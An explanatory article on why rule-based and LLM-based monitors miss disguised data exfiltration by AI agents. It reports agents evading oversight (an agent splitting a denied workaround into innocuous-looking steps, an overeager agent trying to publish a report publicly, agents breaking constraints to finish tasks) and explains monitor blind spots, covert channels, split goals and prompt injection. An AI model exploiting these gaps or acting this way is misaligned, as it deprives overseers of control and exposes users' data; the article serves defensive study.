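# Why rule-based and LLM-based monitors miss disguised data exfiltration by AI agents

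## What agent monitors do and what counts as exfiltration

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a web browser or an e-mail account. It takes a task from a user, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, until it finishes the task or stops. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something outside the agent. An agent with both kinds can read a confidential file and send it to somebody.

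A monitor is a separate system that inspects an agent's actions and allows, flags or blocks them. An action is one tool call, with its arguments, that the agent proposes or makes. People can also do this job, but they tire of it. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering account of the automated check that can replace those prompts.

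Monitors are meant to prevent harms such as exfiltration, the movement of data to a recipient who is not authorised to hold it. A monitor that catches almost every openly harmful request can still miss a leak in which no single action looks harmful, often because of limits in the evidence it receives.

### The path of one action

For example, an office agent at a small insurance firm can read customer records and send messages. A clerk asks it to tell a customer when her policy renews. The language model cannot open the customer database directly, so it writes a structured request that names the record-reading tool and supplies the customer's number as an argument. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the call and returns the record as text. The model then proposes a second action, which is to send a message with the renewal date to the customer's address.

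A blocking monitor runs after that proposal and before the message is sent. It receives a record describing the message. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives this record seven fields, including the type of action, the tool, the arguments and the raw payload. Yang treats the monitor as a function that takes the session's history and the proposed action and returns a verdict with a risk level, a confidence and an explanation. Of the four possible verdicts, "allow" and "warn" let the action run, "block" stops it, and "review" passes it to a person or a second policy. If the checker crashes, the verdict defaults to "review".

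Commercial systems do not run this check on every action. In Claude Code, tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder. A language model classifies all other actions, first with a quick yes or no, then with longer reasoning only for those flagged in the first pass. If an action is denied, the agent receives the reason so that it can look for a safer approach. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and prompts the user.

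Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it may act freely. When an action would cross the boundary, a second agent reviews the request. OpenAI's developer documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from the company's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After those denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

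Letting harmless-looking calls through unchecked saves time and money, but it makes leaks harder to catch, because every leak involves reading data as well as sending it. If the office agent ran under Claude Code's rules, opening a customer record would change nothing and so would trigger no check. The monitor would have to catch the leak when the agent tried to send the data.

Some actions never reach a monitor because they take a route that has none. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and analyzes which of them each of eight designs would check. A gateway in front of the agent's tools receives the full content of every request that passes through it, but a program that the agent starts can bypass it by opening its own network connection. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, records nearly every action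 but not the payload content. It could log that the office agent had opened a connection without showing whether a renewal date or the whole customer list went through it. According to the paper's analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every design except the one in the kernel.

A monitor can also review an agent's work after the fact. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system that reviews OpenAI's internal coding sessions, including the agent's reasoning and tool outputs, within 30 minutes after they end. In five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate internal tests. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the system misses on real traffic.

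The choice between the two arrangements matters more for leaks than for most harms, because a firm cannot undo the leak of a customer list the way it can restore a deleted file from a backup. A blocking monitor can prevent the damage, but it has to judge each message without seeing later steps, and quickly enough that users do not switch it off. An after-the-fact reviewer can see the complete session, but by then the data has gone.

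### Exfiltration depends on authorisation

Exfiltration is usually defined as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), takes this wording from the US standards agency NIST. NIST's *information exchange* defines the legitimate counterpart as access to data or its transfer across a system boundary "in order to accomplish a mission or business function". Data leaves the system in both cases. The only difference is whether the transfer is authorised, and neither the file nor the destination address shows that.

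Suppose the insurance firm employs an outside agency to collect overdue premiums, and the office agent e-mails the agency a file of late accounts. This is ordinary business while the contract runs, but sending the same file to the same address a week after the contract ends is a leak. The two actions can match character for character, so no monitor that reads only the action could tell them apart. It would also need to know about the firm's contracts.

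An agent can exfiltrate data that it has permission to read. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Claws in Plain Sight* that tool permissions determine whether an agent may use a tool, but not which data it may put into the call, for what purpose or to whom. They borrow from contextual privacy, which describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. For example, a postal address belongs in a delivery order but may not belong in a product-support request, even though the same agent can read it in both cases.

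Someone therefore has to write the authorisation down where the monitor can use it. Claude Code has a setting that lists the domains, storage and services that count as inside. By default, the only trusted place is the code repository the agent is working in. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a further check on whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, since an upload that is routine in one repository can be a leak in another. These checks cover destinations well, but they won't stop data going to the collection agency until someone takes it off the list.

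### Where leaks come from

A leak can begin with indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in data the agent reads. This works because a language model takes in its user's request and the contents of a web page or document as one stream of text, and may follow instructions in either. An incoming customer e-mail could carry such instructions to the office agent. Kim and colleagues cite EchoLeak, in which a malicious document in a company e-mail led an agent to send sensitive data to an attacker's server without any user action.

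An agent can also leak data on its own initiative, without its user's request or approval. Anthropic's engineers distinguish a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own, from an overeager one, which pursues the user's goal by means the user never approved. Overeager agents are well documented. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave four models long tasks that no agent could complete without breaking a documented constraint. Persistence, the tendency to keep working until the task is complete, raised the rate of violations from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate returned to roughly its earlier level only when the user asked for the basis of each action. Anthropic reports a case from its own offices that fits this pattern. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the monitor blocked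 the attempt.

Agents also leak data by mistake. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, collected the computer's stored variables instead and exposed live passwords. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that agents had put more than 13,000 images, including customer records, into public repositories.

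The remedy is to stop the action, whether the cause is a planted instruction, an overeager agent or a mistake, but each cause leaves different traces. A planted instruction leaves hostile text in what the agent read, and an overeager agent may write down its reasons for going around an obstacle. A mistake may leave neither, so a monitor that searches for bad intent can miss the leak.

### Plain requests and disguised attempts

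Some exfiltration attempts are plain unsafe requests, which are instructions or actions whose own text shows the harm. For example, a message might tell the office agent to e-mail every customer record to a private address outside the firm. The message specifies the data, the action and the destination, so a monitor needs little more than that text and a list of the firm's own addresses to detect the attempt.

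Automated monitors do fairly well on such cases, and much better than people. Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. But the danger was visible in the text of each command, so the result gives little guidance on cases where the danger is hidden.

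In a disguised attempt, no single action shows the connection between the protected source and the unauthorised reader. The office agent opens some records for a task, does ordinary work on them, and later sends a message of a kind it sends every day. Each step would pass inspection, yet customer information has reached someone with no right to it. "Disguised" describes how the attempt looks and implies no motive, since an honest mistake can look the same.

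*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in general terms as authorisation that does not compose. A guard can approve every step correctly by its own standard, and the sequence can still break a policy that covers the whole. Agents already produce sequences that hide their purpose in this way, even without an attacker. IT Brief UK reports that one of OpenAI's internal coding agents was denied access and split its workaround into smaller steps so that none looked obviously problematic, before it switched to a permitted approach.

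### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Three rates describe how well a monitor performs. Recall is the share of real attempts that it flags. The miss rate is one minus recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Anthropic's published percentages for the Claude Code classifier, in its first engineering account, convert into these approximate counts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
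|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration attempts (synthetic) | 943 hits | 57 misses | 1,000 |
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 40 false alarms | 9,960 correctly allowed | 10,000 |

Recall is 943 out of 1,000, or 94.3%, the miss rate is 5.7%, and the false-alarm rate is 40 out of 10,000, or 0.4%.

A monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate trade off against each other. A monitor that flagged every action would catch every attempt, but nobody would use it. With the quick first pass alone, Claude Code's classifier would have missed only 18 of the 1,000 attempts, but it would have stopped about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions. The slower second pass removed about 810 of those false alarms but let through 39 more attempts.

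Builders accept that tradeoff because real attempts are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is an attempt to leak data. At the rates in the table, a million actions would yield about 94 correct flags and 4,000 false alarms, or more than forty false alarms for every correct flag. At the first pass's rates, there would be about 85,000 false alarms.

Recall also depends on which attempts the testers chose. The same classifier missed 17% of a small set of 52 real overeager actions, three times its miss rate on the synthetic leaks. A single average can also hide a class of cases, or stratum, that a monitor almost never catches.

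### Kinds of monitor

Monitors differ in the evidence they use and what they do with it. Rule-based monitors compare an action with patterns and lists written in advance, such as forbidden commands or approved addresses. LLM judges are language models that read an action, usually with some of the surrounding session, and decide whether it is acceptable. Data-flow trackers record where data came from and follow it through later steps, as the monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) does. Activation probes check activity inside the agent's neural network, as it runs, for patterns that accompany harmful behaviour. OpenAI lists internal activation monitoring as a complement to action monitoring. Products often combine these types. In Claude Code, for example, fixed rules determine which calls run without review, and an LLM judge evaluates the rest.

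## How rule-based monitors work and what their rules cannot see

A rule-based monitor applies written rules mechanically, so the same action checked against the same records always gets the same verdict. Long before companies had AI agents, they used such rules to control what employees sent out, a practice called data-loss prevention. The rules that matter most for exfiltration check where data is going, whether it looks like a known secret, how much of it is leaving, or whether the whole tool call complies with a policy.

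### Lists of permitted destinations

The simplest rule allows an action if its destination is on a list. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the action or asks the user. The insurance firm's list might contain its own mail domain, its customers' registered addresses and the collection agency.

Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Code sandbox describes a rule-based monitor. Commands in the sandbox reach the network through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside it. The proxy compares the requested hostname with the approved domains and prompts the user about new ones. It does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot check what is being sent. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for exfiltration. Millions of people keep files on that site, and the hostname does not show whose account will receive the data.

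A web address can also carry data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a site receives the full address an agent requests, including any private text in it. Listing trusted sites is only a partial defence, because many of them forward visitors to other sites. OpenAI's rule therefore checks the exact address instead of the site. Its agents fetch an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to user conversations, has already found it on the public web. Otherwise the agent looks for another source or the user sees a warning. An address containing a customer's details would almost certainly not be in the crawler's index.

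This works because most web pages exist before an agent visits them. The office agent's e-mails are new each time, so the firm has no comparable index to check them against.

### Patterns and fingerprints of known secrets

Other rules examine the content. The monitor scans the outgoing text and flags any string that matches the pattern of a secret, such as two letters followed by eight digits for a policy number. Secret scanners work this way, and software companies use them to find passwords and access keys in code.

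*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared nine scanners on real credentials. The best, SecretSifter, found 77.8% of them, and 86.3% of its flags were correct. Titus found only 20.6%, though 78.4% of its flags were correct. SecretFinder raised 1,402 false alarms. Typical false alarms were harmless strings that resemble keys, such as the identifiers that software tools assign to files. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) attributes such errors to missing context, since a pattern cannot distinguish a live password from a sample string of the same form.

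Results on made-up test cases can mislead. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) describes a scanner that had the lowest precision (the share of flags that are correct) on constructed harmless examples. On 292,527 lines of real code from four projects, the same scanner raised the fewest flags, 0.034 per thousand lines compared with 0.208 for Gitleaks. But all ten of its flags were false, and six came from one placeholder address in the documentation.

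A fingerprint describes a particular document. In Microsoft's data-protection product, Purview, an administrator uploads a blank form, and the software stores a hash, a code computed from the form's wording, and compares outgoing documents with it. The administrator chooses how much of the text must match, from 30% to 90%, or requires an exact match. The insurance firm could fingerprint its claim form and block e-mails that contain a completed copy.

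Microsoft lists cases that this method does not detect, including password-protected files, files that contain only images and documents that lack part of the form's original text. The last case matters most for language models because they routinely reword text. If the office agent summarised a claim in an ordinary e-mail, the e-mail would contain the customer's medical history but not the form's wording.

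### Limits on volume and rate

A limit counts messages, records or bytes over a period, regardless of their content. When the count passes a set maximum, the monitor delays or blocks further actions. For example, a maximum of 50 records an hour would stop the office agent from sending out the whole customer list at once, even if the monitor had no rule for recognizing customer records.

The limit on outgoing traffic has to be higher than the traffic in the firm's busiest legitimate hour, which may be when hundreds of renewal notices go out. Any smaller leak passes, and it can still do serious harm, because a password or one customer's diagnosis fits in a single line.

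### Policies over tool arguments

The most flexible rules check the structured fields of a tool call together. Yang's AgentTrust system has 170 of these rules. Each specifies the types of action it covers, a text pattern, a risk level and a verdict. If several rules match, the system applies the most severe verdict. If none matches and the system finds no other risky pattern, the action runs.

AgentTrust reached the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios. It flagged 2.3% of the harmless actions and missed 5.4% of those it should have blocked. A plain list of fifty forbidden patterns flagged no harmless actions but missed 88.4% of the actions it should have blocked. Coverage seems to explain much of this difference. An early version of AgentTrust with 22 rules was right in 44.3% of the same scenarios, and the next version, with 46 more rules and broader patterns, was right in 94.0%.

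Yang wrote both the rules and the scenarios, so these figures mainly show how well the rules cover harms Yang had thought of. Because the test also cleared the session's history between scenarios, it measured how well the rules catch harm visible in a single action. It gives no estimate of how well they catch disguised attempts.

### LeanGuard

AgentTrust permits anything its rules don't describe. LeanGuard, the monitor presented in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), instead denies every call that no rule permits. Its policies are programs in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

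When an agent proposes a call, trusted software takes a snapshot of the relevant database records and combines it with a log of earlier events. LeanGuard then evaluates three types of rule. A permit places the call in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid prohibits the call. The call runs only if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no forbid applies, and no check fails because data is missing or malformed. Rules can also refer to earlier events. For example, the insurance firm could require the agent to open a customer's file before writing to that customer.

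Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decision matches the formal meaning of the policy for every possible history. The proof cannot show that the policy expresses what the firm intended or that the database is accurate.

Such a monitor could handle the case of the collection agency, where sending the file of late accounts is legitimate during the contract but a leak after it ends. In one of LeanGuard's test deployments, every effect of a call needs a grant that names the resource, the operation, the destination and a period of validity. If the grant expired with the contract, the monitor would allow an e-mail sent before that date and block an identical one sent afterwards, but someone would have to record the end date.

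The team tested LeanGuard on five Qwen models, which are open-weight models from Alibaba. The first benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls there, in five categories:

| Category | Problem with the call | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation failure | The customer has not confirmed it, or does not own the record | 572 |
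| Invalid invocation | The agent has no such tool, or an argument is malformed | 551 |
| Temporal incompatibility | A required earlier step, such as identifying the customer, is missing | 411 |
| Policy prohibition | The policy rules it out even with the customer's approval | 313 |
| State incompatibility | Current conditions rule it out, as when a flight has already left | 157 |

The counts add up to more than 1,702 because one call can fall into several categories. Most of these calls were ordinary errors by agents that nobody was attacking. At least 33 forbidden calls ran and changed something without LeanGuard, and none did with it. When the agent received the violated rule and a hint after each denial, task success went from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that chance could explain. When it received only a refusal, success fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant loss.

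On the second benchmark, DTap, which contains attacks, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks, in which the request itself is harmful, from 57.9% to 5.9%. The success rate of indirect attacks, which rely on planted instructions, fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But this deployment granted only read permission, and success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom tasks, which seldom require the agent to change anything, kept their success rate of about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks there fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A read-only policy suits an agent that answers questions about bills, but it would stop most of the office agent's work, which is to send messages.

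In all, 289 attacks still succeeded, though LeanGuard allowed no tool call that changed anything in any of them. The harm was in the text of the agent's reply, such as a misreported bill. Six of the 289 belonged to attack categories for disclosing personal data, phone numbers or credentials. LeanGuard checks only tool calls, but data can also leave in a reply.

### Three questions about an outgoing message

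Monitors usually check whether a message is going to an allowed destination and whether it contains a recognisable secret. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) also asks whether an innocent-looking message carries hidden information, a gap that better destination lists and secret patterns would not close.

An agent can leak data in a message that passes the first two checks, on destination and content. It can word the same renewal notice in many acceptable ways, and a recipient who knows what to look for could learn something from which version arrives. Because the destination is on the list and the text contains only a renewal date, a monitor that checks only those two features has no evidence of a leak.

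Metere traces this problem to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). The confinement problem arises when a customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to prevent it from passing that data to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer can point to the wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

One of Lampson's examples is the bill, in which the program can encode the customer's data because the program's owner must receive a copy. Restricting the form of the bill only reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel. He distinguished it from storage that an outsider can read later and from covert channels, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed, which nobody intended for communication. The office agent's e-mails resemble the bill because the firm needs them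 and so cannot shut them off.

Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson judged it impractical. A second solution is to let the customer determine everything the program puts into these channels. For the office agent, a clerk would have to dictate every message, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Lampson's less demanding alternative, for a customer who can accept some leakage, is to limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

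### Measuring a leak in bits

Metere applies that alternative to agents. The monitor first rewrites each message into a standard form, which removes variations that a reader would not notice. Stricter settings also standardise the wording.

The monitor then gives each destination an allowance of hidden information, measured in bits, that refills at a fixed rate. It estimates the most hidden information each message could hold and subtracts that from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, and an eight-digit number takes about 27 bits. At an allowance of ten bits a day, leaking one such number would take nearly three days.

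To measure what still gets through, Metere hid random bits in test messages, ran the messages through the monitor and had a receiver try to recover the bits. If X is the hidden bit and Y the recovered one, the remaining capacity is their mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of hidden and recovered bit, and p is how often each occurs. A receiver that is always right gets one bit for every bit hidden. A receiver that is right 90% of the time, whether the hidden bit is 0 or 1, gets about 0.53 bits. One that can only guess gets zero. Metere also corrects for small samples, where lucky guesses can look like a leak.

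Measuring capacity can reveal failures that don't show up in recall. Under the monitor's default settings, most of the stages that could damage a legitimate message only write to a log. Several kinds of hidden content therefore got through in full, even though the monitor flagged every test message containing them, a recall of 100%. Averaged over the text tests, the default settings removed 60.2% of the capacity and full enforcement removed 100%. Metere describes the difference as what a firm gives up to have no false alarms when it first installs the monitor.

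Metere works for Enclawed, which makes this product, and also built the hiding methods used in the tests. The 100% figure applies to those methods, and other methods could give different results. The measure is easier to trust, because anyone can add a method and rerun the test. Some leakage will always remain, since an agent can convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

Even a monitor that always answered the third question correctly would miss some leaks. If the firm had not updated its rules, the file of late accounts would pass all three checks on its way to the former collection agency, because nothing in it is disguised and the rules still allow both its content and its destination.

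### What rules do well

Rule-based checks are fast. AgentTrust took a median of 1.72 milliseconds per action, while an LLM judge in the same comparison took 1,345 milliseconds. At AgentTrust's speed, a monitor can check every action, including the file reads that Claude Code allows without review.

Rule-based monitors are also repeatable. When a tester finds a miss, the same input will reproduce it, and a corrected rule will catch it. Yang notes that, by contrast, the LLM judge's provider did not guarantee identical answers even at the judge's most predictable setting.

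Persuasive text also cannot change a rule's verdict. LeanGuard accepts only trusted records as evidence, so a planted note claiming that the customer has already approved a payment has no effect. This protection depends on how those records are produced. In the τ²-bench tests, a language model simulated the screen on which a customer would confirm an action. It sometimes produced a wrong confirmation, which LeanGuard then accepted as fact.

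### Why tighter rules raise more false alarms

A rule can separate leaks from ordinary work only by the features it checks. A disguised leak shares those features with legitimate messages, so a stricter setting stops more of both. According to Microsoft's documentation, its low-confidence setting produces the fewest misses and the most false alarms, and its high-confidence setting does the opposite. If the insurance firm lowered the required match for its claim form from 80% to 40%, it would catch more partial copies but also flag harmless letters that quote the form's standard wording.

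Caution about unknowns can also block legitimate work. Metere's monitor deliberately overestimates how much a message could hide, so a legitimate attachment can use up the allowance. LeanGuard stops any call whose effect it cannot determine. It stopped 5,792 such calls on DTap, and almost half were general shell commands, which coding agents use routinely. In 1,918 DTap runs, an agent failed a harmless task with LeanGuard that it had completed without it. In 810 of these runs, LeanGuard first intervened because the task required a change that nobody had authorised. In another 992, it had refused to register a patient.

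False alarms also weaken the monitor over time, because frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking. OpenAI gives this as a reason for not relying on a strict list of sites.

Giving a rule more evidence works better than making its comparison stricter. OpenAI's crawler and LeanGuard's expiring grants both improve the verdict by supplying a fact from outside the message. For many disguised leaks, the missing fact is that a harmless-looking sentence came from a protected record several steps earlier. A rule can use that fact only if a label stays attached to the data from the record to the message.

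## How LLM monitors judge actions and why they miss harmless-looking ones

An LLM monitor, also called an LLM judge, can interpret what it reads, so it doesn't need a pattern for every kind of harm as a rule-based monitor does. If the office agent reworded a customer's diagnosis in an ordinary e-mail, the e-mail would no longer match the claim form's fingerprint, but a language model could still recognise the medical information. But the monitor has to work out what an action does and whether anyone permitted it, usually from an incomplete record of the session, and it can get either wrong.

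### From a policy to a verdict

The builder of an LLM monitor writes its instructions, called the policy prompt, and chooses how much of the session it reads. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model trained to check an agent's tool calls before they run. The model's prompt contains the user's request, the history so far, the proposed action and the list of available tools. The model must write a short rationale covering the evidence behind the action, the goal it serves and what would happen if it ran, and then answer "safe" or "unsafe".

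The monitor would label the office agent's renewal message "safe". The rationale might be that a clerk asked for the message, that it goes to the customer's registered address and that it contains only a date.

Many monitors give a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, and raise a flag when the score reaches a threshold. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared 17 monitor configurations that work this way, most of which used a scale from 1 to 10. They usually ran the model five times on the same input and averaged the scores. They set each threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 10% of harmless sessions.

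The threshold can matter as much as the model's judgement. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, ranked harmful sessions above harmless ones about as well as the other models. But the team could run it only once per message, so its scores were all whole numbers. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless sessions, which was over the limit for false alarms. The only higher threshold was 10, which caught just 55% of harmful sessions.

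### What Claude Code's classifier reads

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check by a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. The classifier's policy prompt combines fixed instructions with three parts that users can edit: the trusted environment, more than twenty rules about what to block, and a few exceptions. The classifier compares each action with the blocking rules, then with the exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it.

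The fixed instructions require the classifier to judge an action's real effect, whatever its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution. It gave agents dangerous instructions on a real operating system and compared each agent's final reply with what had happened on the machine. In 3% to 5% of cases, depending on the model, the operation had run even though the reply refused it or did not confirm it.

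Anthropic also removes tool outputs from the classifier's input, because planted instructions arrive through them. A separate scanner reads those outputs and warns the agent about suspicious text. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs these outputs, since sending passwords to an outside address is against the user's wishes regardless of what prompted it.

That argument works for plainly unsafe requests but is weaker for disguised leaks. The classifier could see that the office agent opened a customer's record and later sent a message, but it could not read the record. If the message contained a reworded line from the record, the classifier would have to guess where the line came from. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also cannot tell whether the agent found a detail in a tool's output or made it up.

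The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool outputs to its input. It missed the fewest of these actions when given only tool calls, but it then also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

### What the two stages catch

The classifier's quick first stage is instructed to block when in doubt. The slower second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, using the same material.

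| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 tested) | Real overeager actions missed (52 tested) | Synthetic exfiltration attempts missed (1,000 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only turn a flag into an approval, so the figures imply that the first stage flagged about two-thirds of the missed leaks and the second stage then reasoned that they were acceptable. The same happened to roughly 60% of the missed overeager actions, although 52 cases are too few for a precise rate.

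Anthropic's August 2026 comparison of the classifier with human testers used only clearly dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The testers refused about 17% of commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

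### Subtasks judged without their goal

A monitor can misjudge a step because it lacks information about the step's purpose. This problem arises in Anthropic's auto mode when an agent delegates work to a second agent, or subagent. In the subagent's session, the first agent's instruction appears as the user's message, so any task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the task, while the user's original request is still visible, and again on the subagent's actions before the results come back.

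A user can also split a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. Chen and colleagues (2025) built DecomposedHarm, a collection of such tasks in which people checked how each goal was split. Pramod and colleagues used a language model to turn 582 of these tasks into full agent sessions, with three to thirteen requests each. They added sessions in which a tool's output contained a planted instruction, and harmless sessions of both types for comparison.

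They then varied what the monitor read and what it had to rate. In the table, "caught in time" means the first flag came after the agent committed to a harmful step and no later than the tool call that achieved the goal. The monitor in every row is Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Split goals caught | Caught in time | Planted instructions caught | Caught in time |
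|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The whole conversation | The intent of all the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% | Over the false-alarm limit | – |
| The whole conversation | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotes taken from the conversation | The agent's suspiciousness | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

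Reading the whole conversation helped monitors in both types of session. A monitor that rated the agent's action caught 94.3% of split goals with the whole conversation and 78.4% with only the current message.

The monitor's accuracy also depended on the question it was asked. Asking about the intent of the conversation worked for split goals but failed for planted instructions, because the hostile text was present even in harmless sessions, where the agent had ignored it. The monitor gave 63% of those sessions the highest possible score, so no threshold could keep its false alarms under 10%. Asking about the agent's current action avoided this problem, since an agent that ignores a planted instruction takes no harmful action.

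Most of the badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 were for preparation, such as drafting a deceptive document. An early flag can still prevent a leak, but it interrupts work before the agent has done any harm. The timing figures are optimistic because the team chose each threshold using the test sessions. Fixing the thresholds beforehand barely changed recall, but the monitor that read the whole conversation and rated the action was then on time in only 26% of split-goal sessions, compared with 33% for the one that read a single message.

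These results probably overstate how well memory works against a fully disguised leak, in which no single message looks suspicious. A monitor that read one message at a time still caught 78.4% of the split goals, so most of those sessions contained a message that looked suspicious by itself.

### Misread tool effects and authorisation

A monitor given the goal may still misjudge what a tool does or what the user allowed. Zheng and colleagues assigned a main cause to each of the 575 mistakes that StepGuard made on five benchmarks, of which 307 were false alarms and 268 were misses.

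No single cause explained most of StepGuard's misses. It overlooked malicious intent in 53 cases, misunderstood what a tool did or failed to recognise a malicious use of one in 47, and overlooked a violation of authorisation or privacy in another 47. A further 47 cases required it to connect risks across several steps. Another 44 involved planted instructions whose danger depended on context, and the remaining 30 had other causes.

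In one missed case, an agent submitted academic work under another person's identity. StepGuard found no planted instruction, leaked data or damage to a system, so it judged the behaviour safe. It had checked for familiar types of harm, but not whether the agent was entitled to act in that person's name.

Auto mode has a similar weakness. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier sometimes treated such a request as permission, or treated approval of one action as covering a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

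An office agent could unintentionally disclose private data through the same ambiguity. Suppose a clerk asks it to keep the collection agency informed about a customer's account, and it sends the agency the unpaid balance and a note about the customer's illness. The request covers the balance but not the illness. A monitor that checks only for a related instruction would find the clerk's request and could let the whole message through.

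Anthropic later put exfiltration in a category that the classifier should never approve, even if the user seems to have agreed. Users who want to take such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier therefore no longer has to decide whether the user consented, but it still has to recognise the message as exfiltration.

Making a monitor more suspicious is not a simple remedy either, because monitors also flag harmless actions. Harmless uses of sensitive tools caused 134 of StepGuard's 307 false alarms, and another 79 came from sessions that contained something suspicious which the agent had handled safely. To reduce both types of error, Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on sets of sessions that are identical up to one action, which is unsafe in one version and safe in the others. They also included harmless sessions that used the same tools, so that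 the model would not learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.

### Effects left unstated

A command's consequences may not be obvious from its text. Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents would refuse dangerous instructions more often if they first had to describe the consequences. The experiment measured the agents' own refusals, so it offers only indirect evidence about separate monitors.

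The team gave OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a computer, 117 dangerous instructions. They then added a rule requiring the agent, before acting, to state the action's concrete effect, including any data it would send or expose, and to say whether the effect was harmful or the request malicious. If either was true, the agent had to refuse.

The rule reduced the share of instructions that the agent carried out from 71.5% to 18.2% with Deepseek-v3.2, and from 40.6% to 10.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The drop was largest for instructions to communicate with the outside world, such as sending a credential to an unknown mailbox. Without the rule, Deepseek-v3.2 carried out 96.7% of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 70%. With it, neither carried out any, though this category contained only ten instructions. The rule was less effective against instructions to run code. Deepseek-v3.2 still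 carried out 31.9% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 14.5%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents do not see outgoing messages as risky on their own, but recognise the harm once they have described it. The rule also told the agents when to refuse, so the description alone may not explain the whole effect. Because every instruction in the test was dangerous, the results do not show how often the rule would stop legitimate work.

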